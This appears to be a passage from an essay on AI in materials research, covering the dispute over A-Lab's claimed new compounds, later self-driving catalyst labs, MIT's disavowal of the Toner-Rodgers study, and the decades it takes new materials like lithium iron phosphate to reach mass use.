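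In 17 days A-Lab tried 353 recipes and, by the corrected count, made 36 of its 57 targets. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes based on the literature, so most of the successes relied on what chemists had already published. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. People made two of these targets by grinding the samples again and heating them to higher temperatures, which is standard practice but wasn't an option in A-Lab's software.

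### The dispute over A-Lab's discoveries

The paper originally claimed more. Its title referred to "novel materials", and it reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then went through the X-ray data. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

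Much of their critique concerns disorder in crystals. In the computed materials, every element has its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. An ordered version of a known disordered crystal might count as new, but someone has to show that it is ordered. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable, and Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that it was at a "completely novice human level".

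Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They had removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake. After checking the data by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and called four inconclusive.

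The correction drops the claim of discovery but maintains that A-Lab can make many of the compounds it targets, even if some come out disordered. That is still useful, because chemists have far more predicted materials than they can test. Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying them all would take about 1,800 years. A thousand such laboratories could do it in under two years, but someone would still have to find out which materials were useful, since A-Lab tested only whether it had made them.

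### Newer results

Later self-driving laboratories have searched directly for useful properties. In 2025, a team at MIT reported in *Nature* on CRESt, a robotic system that looked for a better fuel-cell catalyst. Over three months it explored more than 900 combinations of ingredients. The best, a mixture of eight elements, delivered about nine times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Part of that gain comes from using less palladium, which is expensive. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals.

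These results are more valuable than a list of new compounds, because a better catalyst is useful whether or not anybody has made it before. But in both cases people had decided what to look for and built the equipment. A-Lab heats powders in ordinary air, so however many recipes it tried, it could never have found a reaction like Haber's, which needs more than 100 atmospheres. To make that kind of discovery, an AI scientist would have to realise that its equipment was inadequate and get somebody to build a new apparatus.

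### The study that MIT disavowed

For a few months, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up materials research in practice. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have studied 1,018 scientists at a large American company that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teams. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovation.

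In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and that it had asked for the paper's withdrawal. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked for their guidance, said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT didn't publish its reasons, citing student privacy laws.

By then, the paper had influenced forecasts and public discussion. It was easy to believe, partly because the effects it reported shrank at each step from discovery to product, as the theory of bottlenecks would predict. Its numbers should now be given no weight, and forecasts should be discounted to the extent that they relied on them. The episode is also a reason to be wary of other dramatic claims about research inside companies, since outsiders usually can't see the data.

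### From a new material to mass use

New materials don't need clinical trials, but they can still take decades to reach most of their users. Lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, is one example. Researchers at the University of Texas reported it in 1997. It was cheap and safe but conducted electricity badly, so other groups made the particles smaller and coated them with carbon. It was in power tools by about 2006. By 2024, it made up nearly half of the world market for electric-car batteries, according to the International Energy Agency.

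| Stage | Ammonia | Lithium iron phosphate | What an AI scientist could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that it works in a laboratory | 1909 | 1997 | Most of the work, if it has suitable robots |
| Turning it into a product | 1909–1913 | 1997 to about 2006 | Searches for better recipes and designs, but only some of the testing |
| Building factories and finding customers | From 1913 | From about 2006 | Factory design, but little of the construction |
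| Mass use | After 1950 | Nearly half of electric-car batteries by 2024 | Very little directly |

AI can shorten testing without speeding up the experiment. If a battery has to survive 3,000 charges and a laboratory can do six a day, a full test takes 500 days. In 2019, a team from MIT, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning on data from the first 100 charges to predict how long lithium iron phosphate batteries would last, with an error of about 9 per cent. At six a day, 100 charges take about 17 days. A carmaker would presumably still want full tests before promising customers a ten-year battery, but researchers could drop bad candidates much earlier.

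Lithium iron phosphate took nine years to get from publication to power tools and another 18 to reach nearly half of the car market. If AI had cut the nine years to one and changed nothing else, the whole process would have taken 19 years instead of 27, making it 1.4 times as fast. But the later 18 years also included research, such as finding cheaper ways to make the material and to pack the cells into a car. If such research accounted for half of those 18 years (an invented share) and AI did all the research ten times as fast, the process would take about 11 years. About nine of those years would go to building factories, winning over carmakers and waiting for drivers to replace their cars.

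Discoveries that fit into existing factories could spread much sooner. Smil notes that Haber and Bosch would still recognise the main features of a modern ammonia plant, so adopting a better catalyst might require little more than loading it into existing plants. But that would mostly make fertiliser cheaper, a much smaller change than making it plentiful. A material that made energy extremely cheap might have effects as large as those of Haber's discovery, but people would have to build most of the power stations, cables and machines needed to use it.
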